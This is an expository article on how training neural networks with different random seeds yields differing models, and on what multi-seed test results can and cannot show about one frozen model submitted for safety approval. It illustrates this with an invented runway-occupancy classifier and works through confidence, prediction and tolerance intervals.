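# What training with many random seeds shows about a deployed model and about the process that produced it

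## Random seeds, sibling models and the model that is approved

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers called weights. Training sets the weights using example data. It uses random values at several points, which come from a pseudo-random number generator, a routine that turns one starting number, the random seed, into a long, repeatable stream of random-looking numbers. A developer who trains the same network on the same data with ten different seeds gets ten different models, and usually puts only one of them into service.

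Developers often test all ten models anyway and publish a mean and a spread, which describe how the training tends to turn out. Someone who has to approve a product needs to know whether the one model inside it is safe enough, and it isn't obvious how relevant the other nine are to that.

### Why identical data give different models

*Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (Summers and Dinneen, 2021) lists the sources of randomness in training. The computer sets the initial weights at random, then shuffles the training examples and adjusts the weights after each small batch, so a different shuffle produces a different sequence of adjustments. Many developers also flip or crop images at random to add variety to the training data (augmentation), and some switch off random parts of the network at each step (dropout). Low-level arithmetic routines on graphics processors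 can also add the same numbers in a different order from one run to the next.

Summers and Dinneen varied one source of randomness in training at a time, such as the starting weights, and trained 100 networks for each source. The networks sorted small photographs from a standard collection, CIFAR-10, into ten classes with about 90% accuracy. Each source alone had nearly the same effect, and varying all of them together had hardly more. With a single source varied, accuracy differed between runs with a standard deviation of 0.22 to 0.25 percentage points, and any two networks gave different answers on more than a tenth of the test images.

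Training amplifies even tiny differences. Summers and Dinneen changed one weight by the smallest amount that a 32-bit number allows and left everything else identical. After three passes through the data (epochs), one run had 41% accuracy and the other had 31%. Both ended near 90%, but over repeated trials these one-bit changes produced roughly as much variability as any other source. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, replicated the finding by multiplying a single weight by 1.001, a change thousands of times bigger but still small. In long training runs, the altered network and the original disagreed on 5.14% of predictions, compared with 5.19% for two networks with different seeds. In short runs, the altered weight had less effect than a new seed.

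How long this sensitivity lasts is less settled. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) removed every other source of randomness, nudged one of two identical networks once, and trained both to the end. A nudge to one weight reliably made the two networks diverge if it came early in training, but not if it came later. Summers and Dinneen kept their runs identical for the first 50 of 500 epochs, introduced randomness only then, and still found nearly the full variability. The results probably differ because Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues made a single small change, while Summers and Dinneen's runs were disturbed afresh at every remaining step.

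Many current systems are made by fine-tuning, which means training an existing large model a little further. Kwok and colleagues found pre-trained networks orders of magnitude more stable than freshly initialised ones, though the difference varied widely between tasks. The seed also controls less in fine-tuning. In the runs of *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), it set the starting values of a small group of added weights and the order of the data. Ten such runs show how the fine-tuning varies, but they all use the same base model, so they can't show what would have happened with a different one.

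Recording the seed does not guarantee the same model either. Computers round numbers, so the sum of a long list depends slightly on the order of addition, and that order can vary between runs because graphics processors split the work among thousands of parallel threads. *Non-Determinism in TensorFlow ResNets* (2020) reports that runs on a graphics processor produced different trained models even when they shared seeds for both starting weights and batches. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) reports identical weights after 10,000 steps when all randomness was removed on an ordinary processor. Developers can also force a fixed order of operations on a graphics processor, which slows training by about 15% according to Summers and Dinneen. But according to *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024), such controls do not make results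 match across different types of processor, and the two resulting models can be equally accurate while giving very different predictions. An approval authority that wants to know which model it has approved should therefore keep the weights themselves, not just the seed and the code.

### The frozen model and its training procedure

The training procedure is everything that determines the outcome of training except the seed (the network's design, the data, the optimisation method and its settings). Jordan defines a training configuration in the same way. The fielded model is the one trained model that somebody approves and puts into service, with its weights fixed. A sibling model is trained with the same code, data and settings but a different seed. Multi-seed evidence is the test results from several siblings, usually given as a mean and a spread.

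Freezing a model means fixing its weights. Training stops, the developer stores the weights in a file, and every installed copy runs from that file without further learning. The alternative is online learning, where the weights keep changing in service. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) limits the guidance in its 2024 concept paper on machine learning to models "frozen" at the time of approval, which excludes online learning. In June 2026 the agency released a proposed successor for comment, which it says adds further techniques, such as reinforcement learning, and more autonomous systems (EASA, 2026).

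Once a model is frozen, its error rate on a given source of inputs is a fixed number, though nobody knows it exactly. The training procedure could have produced many different models, so it has a range of error rates, with an average and a spread.

In the late 1990s, Dietterich's *Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms* separated questions about a classifier from questions about the algorithm that produces classifiers. Its example of the first is an instrument for sorting blood cells. The company trains one classifier and sells it inside the device, so the company needs to know that classifier's accuracy. Its example of the second is an email program that learns to filter each user's junk mail. The company ships the learning algorithm, which will produce a different filter for every user, so the company needs to know the algorithm's average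 performance over many outcomes. A frozen, approved model is like the classifier in the blood-cell instrument.

### Test-set error and true error

Test-set error is the share of a finite set of test examples that a model gets wrong. True error is the share it would get wrong over all inputs from the same source. For a model $h$ and a test set $S$ of $n$ examples, each an input $x_i$ with its correct answer $y_i$,

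$$\mathrm{err}_S(h)=\frac{\text{number of } i \text{ with } h(x_i)\neq y_i}{n},\qquad \mathrm{err}(h)=\Pr\big[h(x)\neq y\big],$$

where the probability runs over fresh inputs drawn from that source. Testers can observe only the first quantity and use it to estimate the second. A model with a true error of 5% will average 50 mistakes on sets of 1,000 examples, but 43 on one set and 57 on another should surprise nobody.

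The noise of a finite test set also affects comparisons between siblings. Jordan trained 60,000 networks on CIFAR-10, changing only the seed. They averaged 94.42% accuracy on the 10,000 test images, and a few passed 95%. To check whether the best networks were really better, he split the test images into two halves. The quarter of runs that did best on the first half beat the average on the second half by only 0.02 percentage points, so nearly all of their advantage was specific to the images in the first half. Error measured on the test set had a standard deviation of about 0.15 points between runs, while Jordan estimated the standard deviation of true error at 0.033 points. The between-seed spread is this standard deviation of true error across siblings, with test-set noise removed.

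The correction affects how to read a multi-seed report. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* compares repeat runs to measuring the same object twice to learn a ruler's precision, and attributes any spread on a fixed benchmark to training. This is right for the benchmark itself, but Jordan's networks also differed on a fixed test set, and those differences almost vanished on new images.

Differences between seeds do not always disappear, because their size depends on the property measured and the test conditions. Jordan found a much larger spread on images that differed in kind from the training data. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) gives a more extreme case, using the share of inputs for which a mathematical proof guarantees that small changes will not alter the model's answer. That share had a standard deviation of 28.8% across ten seeds,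 whereas an earlier study found 0.1% for ordinary accuracy on a large image collection. Assessors therefore need stress tests, which test a model under conditions that differ from the training data in a way that matters in use.

### What an approval covers

Rushby (2011), in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, describes safety certification as assuring society that putting a given system into use poses no unacceptable risk of harm. In every industry, certification essentially means examining an argument that evidence about the system justifies certain claims about safety. A safety case sets out the claims, the argument and the evidence explicitly for one system and one stated use. Rushby uses fire in an aircraft's cargo hold to illustrate what the argument must address. An automatic detection and suppression system reduces that hazard, but the applicant for certification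 must then consider how the new system might fail and what hazards it adds.

Rushby divides the evidence into product evidence and process evidence. Product evidence comes from examining the delivered item, for instance by testing it. Process evidence concerns how people built it, including their qualifications, coding standards and reviews. Process assurance is confidence based on showing that developers followed and checked a defined process. The aviation software guidelines DO-178C rely heavily on it.

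Multi-seed evidence fits neither description neatly. It consists of test results, but they come from models that nobody will install, while the approval applies to a single, different file of weights. Dietterich points out that anyone with a fixed classifier and enough separate test data can put a confidence interval on its accuracy without knowing how it was made, even if it was built by interviewing an expert. On that view, results from the sibling models aren't needed to estimate the approved model's accuracy.

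Still, test data for rare conditions are rarely plentiful, and the fielded model came from the same procedure as its siblings. If nothing known beforehand sets one of the models apart, so that any of them could have been fielded, they are exchangeable, and results for some carry information about the rest. Regulators also treat a model's origin as relevant. In a paper for a September 2026 conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) maintained that a machine-learning model's behaviour is inseparable from the data and learning process behind it.

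### An invented example: the runway classifier

The following case and its numbers are invented. A developer builds a vision classifier that determines from a camera image whether a runway is occupied. The application is plausible, since EASA's 2024 concept paper includes visual landing guidance and the detection of debris on runways among its use cases. A real approval would cover the whole system around the classifier and would treat a missed aircraft as worse than a false alarm, but this example uses only the classifier's error rate, which counts both mistakes equally.

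The classifier's error rate must be below 1% on ordinary images and below 4% on images taken when the sun is low. Low-sun images are rare in the training data, so the second requirement needs a stress test.

The developer first trains ten sibling models and tests them all on the same images. It then trains an eleventh model with a new seed, having decided to field that model before seeing how it performed. Finally, the developer freezes the eleventh model and tests it on images that were not used to train any of the models or to test the siblings.

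| | Ordinary images | Low-sun images |
|---|---|---|
| Required error rate | under 1% | under 4% |
| Shared test set for the ten siblings | 10,000 images | 2,000 images |
| Siblings' mean test-set error | 0.80% | 3.0% |
| Standard deviation of the siblings' test-set errors | 0.07 percentage points | 1.2 percentage points |
| Fielded model on fresh images | 82 errors in 10,000 | 90 errors in 2,000 |

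An assessor with this table has to make several decisions in order. The first is what the claim covers, meaning which model and which images. Only then can the assessor calculate what ten siblings predict about an eleventh model, and check whether the siblings share the property in question in low sun as well as in ordinary light. Next, the assessor considers the tests on the eleventh model itself and decides how much weight the sibling results deserve beside them. The assessor then decides where each result belongs in the safety case, where it has to compare well with the process assurance that aviation already accepts. If the developer later retrains the classifier, replaces it or runs several models together, the assessor has to return to the claim and decide again.

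## Stating which claim the evidence is meant to support

In low sun, the ten sibling classifiers of the runway example got 3.0% of their test images wrong on average, which is within the 4% limit. The fielded model got 90 of 2,000 wrong, or 4.5%, which is over it. An assessor would therefore pass the product on the siblings' results alone but reject it on the fielded model's. Both figures can be correct, because the first estimates the average error rate of models from this training process and the second estimates the error rate of one particular model. The developer has to state whether the safety claim is about the process or the fielded model before anyone can judge the evidence for it.

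### Three error rates

Let $D$ be a training set of $n$ examples, $r$ a random seed, and $h_{D,r}$ the model that comes out of training on $D$ with seed $r$. Writing $\mathrm{E}$ for an average over whatever the subscript names, the candidates are

$$\underbrace{\mathrm{err}(h_{D,r})}_{\text{the model's true error}}\qquad \underbrace{\mu(D)=\mathrm{E}_{r}\big[\mathrm{err}(h_{D,r})\big]}_{\text{the seed average}}\qquad \underbrace{\mu_n=\mathrm{E}_{D}\big[\mu(D)\big]}_{\text{the data-and-seed average}}$$

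The model's true error is a property of one set of weights. The seed average is the mean true error of all the models that could result from training on the same data with different seeds. The data-and-seed average is the mean true error when the training set varies too, with $n$ new examples collected from the same source before each run.

Multi-seed runs estimate the seed average. If a developer trains $k$ siblings and tests them on a set $S$, the reported mean is

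$$\hat\mu=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\mathrm{err}_S(h_{D,r_j}).$$

The terms differ only in their seed. Each has expected value $\mu(D)$ over random seeds and test sets, and so does the average of the terms. The training set $D$ is the same throughout, so the results contain no information about how much a different training set would have changed them.

The spread has the same blind spot. Nadeau and Bengio (1999), in *Inference for the Generalization Error*, studied repeated training runs on random portions of one data set, and their algebra applies to siblings as well. If $k$ results all have variance $\delta$, and every pair of them has covariance $\gamma$, then

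$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{mean})=\gamma+\frac{\delta-\gamma}{k},\qquad \mathrm{E}[\text{sample variance}]=\delta-\gamma.$$

For siblings, $\gamma$ is the variance that comes from sharing a training set. Adding seeds does not reduce it, and the observed spread does not include it. Nadeau and Bengio conclude that the spread over reruns on one data set estimates the variance given that data set, which is smaller than the total variance.

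Suppose, for illustration, that new seeds move the true error by a standard deviation of 0.03 percentage points, new training sets move it by 0.05, and the test set is large enough that its sampling error is negligible. The mean of ten siblings then typically differs from the data-and-seed average by 0.051 points, and the mean of a thousand siblings by 0.050. An analyst using only the observed spread would report an uncertainty of 0.009 points for ten siblings and 0.001 for a thousand, which is correct for the seed average but far too small for the data-and-seed average.

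### Dietterich's nine questions

Dietterich's contrast between selling a classifier (the blood-cell instrument) and selling a learning algorithm (the junk-mail filter) is part of a taxonomy of nine statistical questions. The questions differ in whether they involve one field of application or several, classifiers or algorithms, estimating accuracy or choosing between candidates, and a lot of data or a little.

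When data are too scarce for a separate test set, researchers cannot measure a single classifier's accuracy directly. According to Dietterich, they usually estimate the average accuracy of the classifiers the algorithm produces when trained on random data sets of about the same size, and use that average to predict the accuracy of the classifier they have.

Replacing a question about the deployed model with one about models trained with other seeds is a stopgap for missing test data. In the runway example, the developer has 10,000 fresh images taken in ordinary light, so it doesn't need this substitution there. The substitution is easier to justify for low sun, where images are scarce.

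None of Dietterich's nine questions is about the seed average, and those about algorithms all concern new training sets. He does say that a good test has to allow for an algorithm's internal randomness, such as random starting weights, as well as for the choice of training data, the choice of test data and random errors in the labels. Rerunning with new seeds on fixed data varies only the internal randomness, so multi-seed evidence addresses a question that falls between his questions about classifiers and those about algorithms.

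### Artifact and procedure in MultiBERTs

Large language models cost so much to train that most researchers study models that others have released. Thousands of papers study BERT, a language model from Google, and most of them rely on a few public sets of weights. In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) distinguish the artifact, which is one such set of weights, from the procedure, which is the architecture, training data, initialisation scheme and loss function behind it. They were concerned that findings about the artifact might not hold for the procedure, so they trained BERT another 25 times, each time with new starting weights and a new data order. Each run took about four and a half days on 16 of Google's specialised chips.

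The paper defines its target as a model's expected performance, averaged over seeds. All 25 runs used the same text, so the average is over seeds only.

They devised the Multi-Bootstrap to measure the uncertainty in their estimate. An ordinary bootstrap imitates drawing a new sample by drawing at random, with replacement, from the existing one. The Multi-Bootstrap resamples both the seeds and the test examples. The analyst draws 25 seeds from the 25 available, so that some appear more than once and others not at all, then draws a test set from the test examples in the same way and recalculates the average. After a thousand repetitions, the spread of the recalculated averages approximates the error of the original one.

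Choosing what to resample also means choosing which claim to test, as one experiment illustrates. It compared two ways of reducing gender bias in a system that uses the models to work out whom a pronoun refers to. The measure of bias was the correlation between the system's leanings for 60 occupations and actual employment statistics. Both remedies used text with randomly swapped gendered pronouns. Training from scratch on this text gave an average bias of 0.192, and a shorter course of extra training on it gave 0.256. The p-value here is the share of resamples in which the apparent advantage of training from scratch disappeared.

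| What the analyst resamples | What the claim covers | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Seeds only | the two procedures, on these 60 occupations | 0.005 |
| Occupations only | the particular models trained, on other occupations | 0.053 |
| Both | the two procedures, on other occupations | 0.132 |

The same results look like strong evidence for a narrow claim about one model but weak evidence for a broad claim about the training procedure. Sellam and colleagues recommend resampling both training seeds and test examples because they want conclusions about procedures in general.

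Sellam and colleagues were concerned about people drawing conclusions about a training procedure from one artifact. An assessor makes the opposite inference, using results about the procedure to draw a conclusion about one artifact. In their data, the bias correlation before any remedy averaged 0.423 but ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7 depending on the pre-training seed, while accuracy stayed at 62.6%, give or take 1.2 points. Even an assessor who knew the average bias precisely would not know whether the deployed model was nearly free of bias or strongly biased.

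### What cross-validation estimates

Statisticians have studied a closely related gap in cross-validation, the usual method when data are too scarce to set aside a test set. The analyst divides the data into, say, ten parts and trains ten models, leaving out a different part each time and testing each model on the part it has not seen. The analyst then averages the results and usually trains a final model on all the data. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2022), in *Cross-validation*, proved that in the simplest case this average carries no information about whether the final model is better or worse than usual, although it is natural to read it as an estimate of that model's error.

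Their case is linear regression, where each response is a weighted sum of features plus Gaussian noise with constant variance $\sigma^2$, written $y_i=x_i^{\top}\theta+\epsilon_i$. Ordinary least squares chooses the coefficients $\hat\theta$ that minimize the sum of squared errors on the training data. Under these conditions, the cross-validation estimate is statistically independent of the fitted model's true error, given the features.

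The proof is short. Take features with mean zero and covariance matrix $\Sigma$. The fitted model's mean squared error on new examples is

$$\sigma^2+(\hat\theta-\theta)^{\top}\Sigma\,(\hat\theta-\theta),$$

so it depends on the training data only through the coefficients $\hat\theta$.

The cross-validation estimate depends only on the features and the residuals $y_i-x_i^{\top}\hat\theta$, which are what the final model fails to explain in its training data. Suppose the analyst adds $x_i^{\top}\kappa$ to every response, for some fixed vector $\kappa$. The least-squares fit in each of the ten rounds then shifts its coefficients by exactly $\kappa$, so predictions move by the same amount as responses and the errors on the left-out examples don't change. Setting $\kappa=-\hat\theta$ turns the responses into the residuals, so the analyst could have calculated the same estimate from the features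 and residuals alone. By a classical result, the coefficients and residuals are independent given the features when the noise is Gaussian. Given the features, the cross-validation estimate is therefore independent of anything that depends only on the coefficients.

Bates and colleagues restate this using a hypothetical second data set with the same features but fresh noise. Cross-validation on the second data set estimates the first model's error exactly as well as cross-validation on the first model's own data.

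The result was checked by simulation with 100 observations and 20 features, using 2,000 data sets for each fixed set of features. The correlation between the cross-validation estimate and the final model's true error was below 1%. The estimate's correlation with the average true error of the ten models trained during cross-validation was 8.5%. *A Modern Theory of Cross-Validation through the Lens of Stability* (2025) also distinguishes this average from the final model's error. So even here, the estimate tracked the error of the tested models more closely than the error of the model intended for use.

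A cross-validation estimate can be useful even when it is almost independent of the true error of the particular model. Cai, Pellegrini and colleagues (2023), in *Bootstrapping the Cross-Validation Estimate*, simulated 1,000 data sets of 90 observations and 10 features. The cross-validation estimates averaged 0.859 and the true errors averaged 0.851, although the two were almost independent from one data set to the next. Cross-validation estimated the average error well but could not identify which data sets had produced a poor model.

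### How far the linear result carries

The proof uses all of its assumptions, and the independence weakens without them. In simulations with logistic regression, which predicts a yes-or-no outcome, Bates and colleagues found a correlation that was small but larger than for least squares. With ridge regression, which penalises large coefficients, it rose to as much as 15%. They suspect this is because a penalised model overfits less, so the data are more like unseen data when used for testing. If the number of features stays fixed while the data grow, the difference between one model's error and the average becomes negligible compared with the noise in the estimate. *A Honest Cross-Validation Estimator for Prediction Performance* (2025) argues that cross-validation results do contain information about a specific model and can improve an estimate from a single held-out test set.

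The theorem doesn't cover neural networks, and an assessor should not cite it as if it did. For sibling models, the corresponding fact can be shown without it. Once the training set is fixed, each model's true error depends only on its own seed. If the developer drew the seeds independently and chose which model to field without looking at results, the fielded model's true error is independent of the siblings' true errors given $D$, whatever the architecture or the distribution. The siblings therefore help to estimate $\mu(D)$, which nobody knows beforehand, but they give no information about how far the fielded model's true error lies from it.

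The spread matters because, when all the models a training set could produce have nearly the same true error, knowing their average error is almost as good as knowing the error of any one of them. In the runway example, that may be the case in ordinary light, where the siblings' test-set errors had a standard deviation of 0.07 points. It is much less likely in low sun, where the standard deviation was 1.2 points.

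### Claims that extend to new training data

A developer may want to make the stronger claim that the method works and would work again with a newly collected training set. *The Limits of Assumption-free Tests for Algorithm Performance* (Luo and Barber, 2024) investigates how much data such a claim requires. It calls the question of how well one fitted model performs EvaluateModel, and the question of how well an algorithm performs on average over random training sets of size $n$ and random seeds EvaluateAlg. The answer to EvaluateAlg is the data-and-seed average $\mu_n$.

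EvaluateModel is easy as long as some data remain for testing. EvaluateAlg can be close to impossible with the same data. Luo and Barber consider an analyst who has $N$ labelled examples and wants to show that $\mu_n$ is below a threshold $\tau$. The analyst may run the algorithm any number of times, on any subset of the data or even on simulated data, but may not reason from its code. The test must also be valid for every algorithm and every source of data, which means that it wrongly certifies a bad algorithm with probability at most $\alpha$. When the loss has an upper limit, as it does when each answer is simply right or wrong, the test's power (its chance of certifying an algorithm that really is good) is at most

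$$\alpha\left(1+\frac{\tilde\tau-\mu_n}{R_{\max}-\tilde\tau}\right)^{N/n},\qquad \tilde\tau=\tau\left(1+\frac{1/\alpha-1}{N}\right).$$

Here $R_{\max}$ is the worst error rate any model could have on that source of data, and $\tilde\tau$ is nearly equal to $\tau$ when $N$ is large. The important part is the exponent $N/n$, the number of complete training sets that the data would fill. The number of training runs does not appear in the formula, so more computing can't lift the limit.

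Luo and Barber give an example with two equally common classes and a threshold of 50%, so the analyst only has to show that the algorithm beats guessing. The analyst has $n+1$ examples, enough to train once and test on the one left over. Even if the algorithm never makes a mistake, the power is at most about $2\alpha$, so with the usual $\alpha$ of 5% it has roughly a one in ten chance of passing. A simple test that comes close to this bound shows why. The analyst splits the data into batches of $n+1$, trains on $n$ examples from each batch, tests on the remaining one and counts the mistakes. Each batch gives one independent trial of the algorithm, and with $n+1$ examples there is only one batch.

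The runway requirement is far stricter than doing better than chance. With $\tau$ at 1%, $\alpha$ at 5% and $R_{\max}$ close to 100%, the bound for a procedure that never errs is about $0.05\times(1/0.99)^{N/n}$. If the developer has only 10% more images than one training set needs, the bound is 5.1%, hardly better than certifying at random. It reaches 100% only when the developer has about 300 times as many images as one training set contains.

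There is one regime in which the two questions merge. Luo and Barber measure stability by $\beta_1$, the average change in the loss on a new example when the analyst removes one example from the training set. For an algorithm without random choices, writing $h_D$ for the model trained on $D$, they show that

$$\mathrm{E}\,\big|\mathrm{err}(h_D)-\mu_n\big|\le 2n\beta_1.$$

If $\beta_1$ shrinks faster than $1/n$ as the training set grows, the right-hand side goes to zero. Every training set then leads to a model with practically the same error, and a single held-out test is enough to answer both questions. Milder stability doesn't help, although the researchers had expected it to help at least a little. For right-or-wrong answers, if the analyst can assume only that $\beta_1$ is at most $2/n$, or at most some larger value, the original bound on power applies unchanged.

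Neural networks probably fall well outside the merging regime. Jordan's networks trained on 50,000 images, for which $2/n$ is 4 in 100,000, but altering a single weight at the start of training changed about 5% of their predictions. Removing one training image may well change as many. Yet Jordan estimated that true error hardly varied between seeds, which is possible because networks that disagree about individual images can still make the same number of mistakes. The stability condition guarantees that the errors agree, but they may also agree without it. An assessor who believes that they agree without it needs measurements to support this, and Jordan's measurement varied only the seed, not the training data.

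### Why rerunning seeds escapes the limit

The impossibility result concerns new training data. A developer who keeps the training set fixed and changes only the seed is estimating $\mu(D)$, and can make as many independent draws as the computing budget allows.

A machine could store the training set and, for each image it receives, train a new network with a new seed and return that network's prediction. Its true error would be $\mu(D)$. The machine is one fixed classifier, so estimating its error is an EvaluateModel question, which the developer can answer with held-out images. Training ten siblings and testing them all on the same images takes less compute and estimates the same number.

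The drawback is that the claim is narrower and does not extend to another training set. This may not matter for a frozen product, because the deployed model came from the same training set as the models trained with other seeds. It would be a serious limitation for the junk-mail program, since every customer supplies different data. In an approval, the broader claim becomes relevant if the developer wants the evidence to count for future versions trained on new images.

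Even the seed average is only an intermediate step for someone who has to approve one model. According to *Improving the Validity and Practical Usefulness of AI/ML Evaluations* (2024), the target in practice is the error of the realised model, since people care about that model's performance. Cai and colleagues agree that this is the relevant quantity in most applications, but they designed their own method to target the average because cross-validation estimates it better. A developer with multi-seed results faces the same temptation to choose a claim to fit the available evidence.

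### Wording the claims for the runway classifier

In the runway example, the ordinary-light requirement could appear in a report in any of the following forms.

| Subject of the claim | Wording | Evidence in the example |
|---|---|---|
| The fielded model | "The network in the approved weights file misclassifies fewer than 1% of ordinary images from the stated source." | 82 errors in 10,000 fresh images |
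| The seed average | "Networks trained with this code, these settings and this training set misclassify, on average over random seeds, fewer than 1% of such images." | Mean of 0.80% over ten siblings |
| The data-and-seed average | "Networks trained with this code and these settings, on newly collected training sets of this size from the same source, misclassify on average fewer than 1% of such images." | None beyond a single training set |

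The low-sun claims have the same form, but with a limit of 4% and a different source of images. A binomial test of the fielded model would determine whether 82 errors in 10,000 are few enough to establish the first claim. Each claim specifies the source of the images because true error is defined only for a given source.

Reports confuse these claims mostly through small choices of wording. An example is the sentence "The classifier's error in low sun is 3.0% ± 1.2 points." A frozen classifier has one true error rate on a given source and no spread across seeds. If the ± comes from training runs with different seeds, the subject of the sentence should be "classifiers trained this way". If it comes from the limited number of test images, the writer should say so and give the deployed model's own figure, which is 4.5%.

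An interval that narrows as the developer trains more siblings is another warning that the claim is about the average error, not the fielded model's. Dividing the standard deviation of 1.2 points by the square root of ten gives about 0.4, so a report might put the low-sun error at "3.0% ± 0.4". That is a rough range for the average, and training a hundred more siblings would narrow it without changing the fielded model's error. To say where one more model's error is likely to fall, the developer needs a prediction interval, which is wider.

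Phrases such as "the process reliably produces" or "performance will carry over to the next release" usually mean that the claim is now about the data-and-seed average. An assessor can check whether the evidence supports such a claim by counting training sets. The runway developer has eleven networks but only one training set, so its evidence does not show how results vary with the training data.

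Sometimes the tested model and the installed one are different files. After testing, developers may retrain on all their data, including the test images, to improve the model. Bates and colleagues show that a held-out test gives a valid estimate for the tested model, but that after refitting the result behaves like an estimate of an average across models. In their linear regression simulations, the resulting intervals were only slightly too narrow, but a retrained neural network can behave quite differently in rare conditions even if its overall accuracy is the same. Comparing digital fingerprints of the tested and installed weights shows whether they differ.

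Comparisons with an older product need the same care, because the developer often has only one training run of the older model. Sellam and colleagues advise reporting where such a model falls relative to the range of the new ones, and making no claim about how much its results would have varied across seeds. When they did this with the original BERT, it fell inside the range of their 25 models on most tasks, beat all of them at recognising duplicate questions and did worse than they did at answering questions about a text. Chance may explain part of this, but they had also used a newer copy of the training text and somewhat different settings, so the original differed from their models in more than its seed.

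## Calculating what sibling models predict about the fielded one

An assessor can use the ten siblings' low-sun results (mean error 3.0%, standard deviation 1.2 points) to calculate a confidence interval for the mean, a prediction interval for one further model and a tolerance bound for nearly all models.

### Three intervals from ten results

Let $k$ be the number of siblings, $\bar e$ the mean of their test-set errors and $s$ the standard deviation. The formulas below assume that the developer drew the seeds independently and that errors across models follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution.

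The confidence interval for the mean is a range for the seed average $\mu(D)$:

$$\bar e \pm t\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{k}}.$$

The factor $t$ comes from Student's t distribution with $k-1$ degrees of freedom, which allows for $s$ being a rough estimate. For ten runs and 95% confidence, $t$ is 2.262, so the interval is 3.0 ± 0.86, or 2.14% to 3.86%, which is entirely below the 4% limit.

The prediction interval is a range for the result of one further model. That result differs from the siblings' mean for two reasons. The new model departs from the true average, with variance $\sigma^2$, and the siblings' mean misses the true average too, with variance $\sigma^2/k$. The variances add, which gives

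$$\bar e \pm t\,s\sqrt{1+\frac{1}{k}}.$$

For low sun this is 3.0 ± 2.85, or 0.15% to 5.85%. Training more siblings shrinks the $1/k$ but not the 1. The same gap appears in tests of physical parts. *Statistical Intervals Part 2*, by Luko and Neubauer, uses 22 adhesion tests on alloy specimens, for which the 95% confidence interval for the mean is 12.14 to 15.28. Their formula gives a prediction interval of 6.16 to 21.26 for the 23rd specimen, which is nearly five times as wide.

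An authority may prefer a statement about nearly all the models that the procedure could produce. The one-sided tolerance bound provides one. With 95% confidence, at least 95% of models have an error below

$$\bar e+g\,s,\qquad g=\frac{1}{\sqrt{k}}\;t_{k-1,\,0.95}\big(\sqrt{k}\,z_{0.95}\big).$$

Here $z_{0.95}=1.645$ is the 95th percentile of the standard normal distribution, and $t_{k-1,\,0.95}(\delta)$ is the 95th percentile of the noncentral t distribution, a shifted version of Student's t distribution. For ten runs, $g$ is 2.911, so the bound is about 6.5%.

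Suppose the developer trained more siblings, and the mean and standard deviation stayed the same.

| Low sun, limit 4% | 10 siblings | 100 siblings | Unlimited siblings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence interval for the mean | 2.14% to 3.86% | 2.76% to 3.24% | exactly 3.0% |
| Prediction interval for one further model | 0.15% to 5.85% | 0.61% to 5.39% | 0.65% to 5.35% |
| 95%/95% upper tolerance bound | 6.5% | 5.3% | 5.0% |

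As more siblings are trained, only the confidence interval shrinks to zero. The other two intervals settle at widths that reflect how much the models differ. The procedure's average meets the 4% limit, but the chance that one more model exceeds it is about 22%, based on ten siblings. With unlimited siblings, that chance would still be 20%. The fielded model's 4.5% is therefore unremarkable for this procedure.

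### What ten runs cannot show

The normal assumption matters little for the confidence interval, because averages tend towards a normal distribution even when the individual values don't follow one. The other two intervals depend on it heavily because they describe individual models. The assumption looks doubtful in low sun, where the prediction interval almost reaches zero. Error rates can't go below zero, so the real distribution probably has a longer tail towards high error rates. If so, the upper limits of 5.85% and 6.5% are too low.

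Rare bad seeds are a more serious problem. Suppose one seed in twenty produces a model that fails badly in low sun. Ten runs would miss all such seeds 60% of the time ($0.95^{10}$), and the reported mean and spread would then not reflect them. If none of ten runs fails, an assessor can conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than 26% of seeds lead to failure.

The normal assumption is unnecessary if there are enough runs. The worst of $k$ independent runs is at least as bad as 95% of all possible models with probability $1-0.95^k$. That probability first reaches 95% at 59 runs, compared with the ten runs needed for the 95%/95% statement under the normal assumption.

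Picard (2021), in *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, trained a small image classifier 10,000 times to look for extreme seeds. Accuracy averaged 90.02% with a standard deviation of 0.23 points, and the worst run scored 89.01%, 4.4 standard deviations below the mean. If accuracy were normally distributed with that spread, only about one in twenty sets of 10,000 runs would include a score that low. The worst seed was still only about one percentage point below the mean, so none of the 10,000 was disastrous, but a developer with ten runs could not have known that.

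Resampling the runs doesn't solve the problem, because no resample can contain a run worse than the worst one trained. *Synthetic and Derived Training Images for Campus Waste Detection* (2026) trained waste detectors with four seeds per setting and calculated bootstrap intervals by resampling the four results. The paper cautions that these intervals describe only the variation among the observed runs.

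### Removing the noise of the test set

In ordinary light, the siblings' test error averaged 0.80%, with a standard deviation of 0.07 points. The tolerance bound is 1.004%, just over the 1% limit. But the requirement concerns true error, and part of the standard deviation is test-set noise. Jordan derived an estimator that subtracts this noise.

Let $e_i(h)$ be 1 if model $h$ gets test image $i$ wrong and 0 if it gets it right. Test-set error is the average of $n$ such values, so its variance across seeds, with the test images fixed, is

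$$\mathrm{Var}_h[\mathrm{err}_S(h)]=\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i}\mathrm{Var}_h[e_i(h)]+\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i\neq j}\mathrm{Cov}_h[e_i(h),e_j(h)].$$

The variances in the first sum would be positive even if every model had the same true error, because some images are borderline and whether a model gets them right depends on its seed. Real differences in quality appear in the covariances, because if some models are better overall, a model that gets one image right is more likely to get another right.

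The link is exact on average. For two images drawn independently from the source, the expected value of $e_i(h)\,e_j(h)$ for a given model is $\mathrm{err}(h)^2$. Averaging over models and subtracting the square of the mean error leaves the variance of true error across seeds. Each of the $n(n-1)$ covariances therefore has the between-seed variance as its expected value, and rearranging gives

$$\hat\sigma^2=\frac{n}{n-1}\left(\mathrm{Var}_h[\mathrm{err}_S(h)]-\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i}\mathrm{Var}_h[e_i(h)]\right).$$

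This estimator is unbiased: its average over many random test sets is the true between-seed variance. With only ten siblings, it stays unbiased if the analyst uses sample variances (dividing by nine). The estimate can be negative, in which case the results show no sign of real differences between the models.

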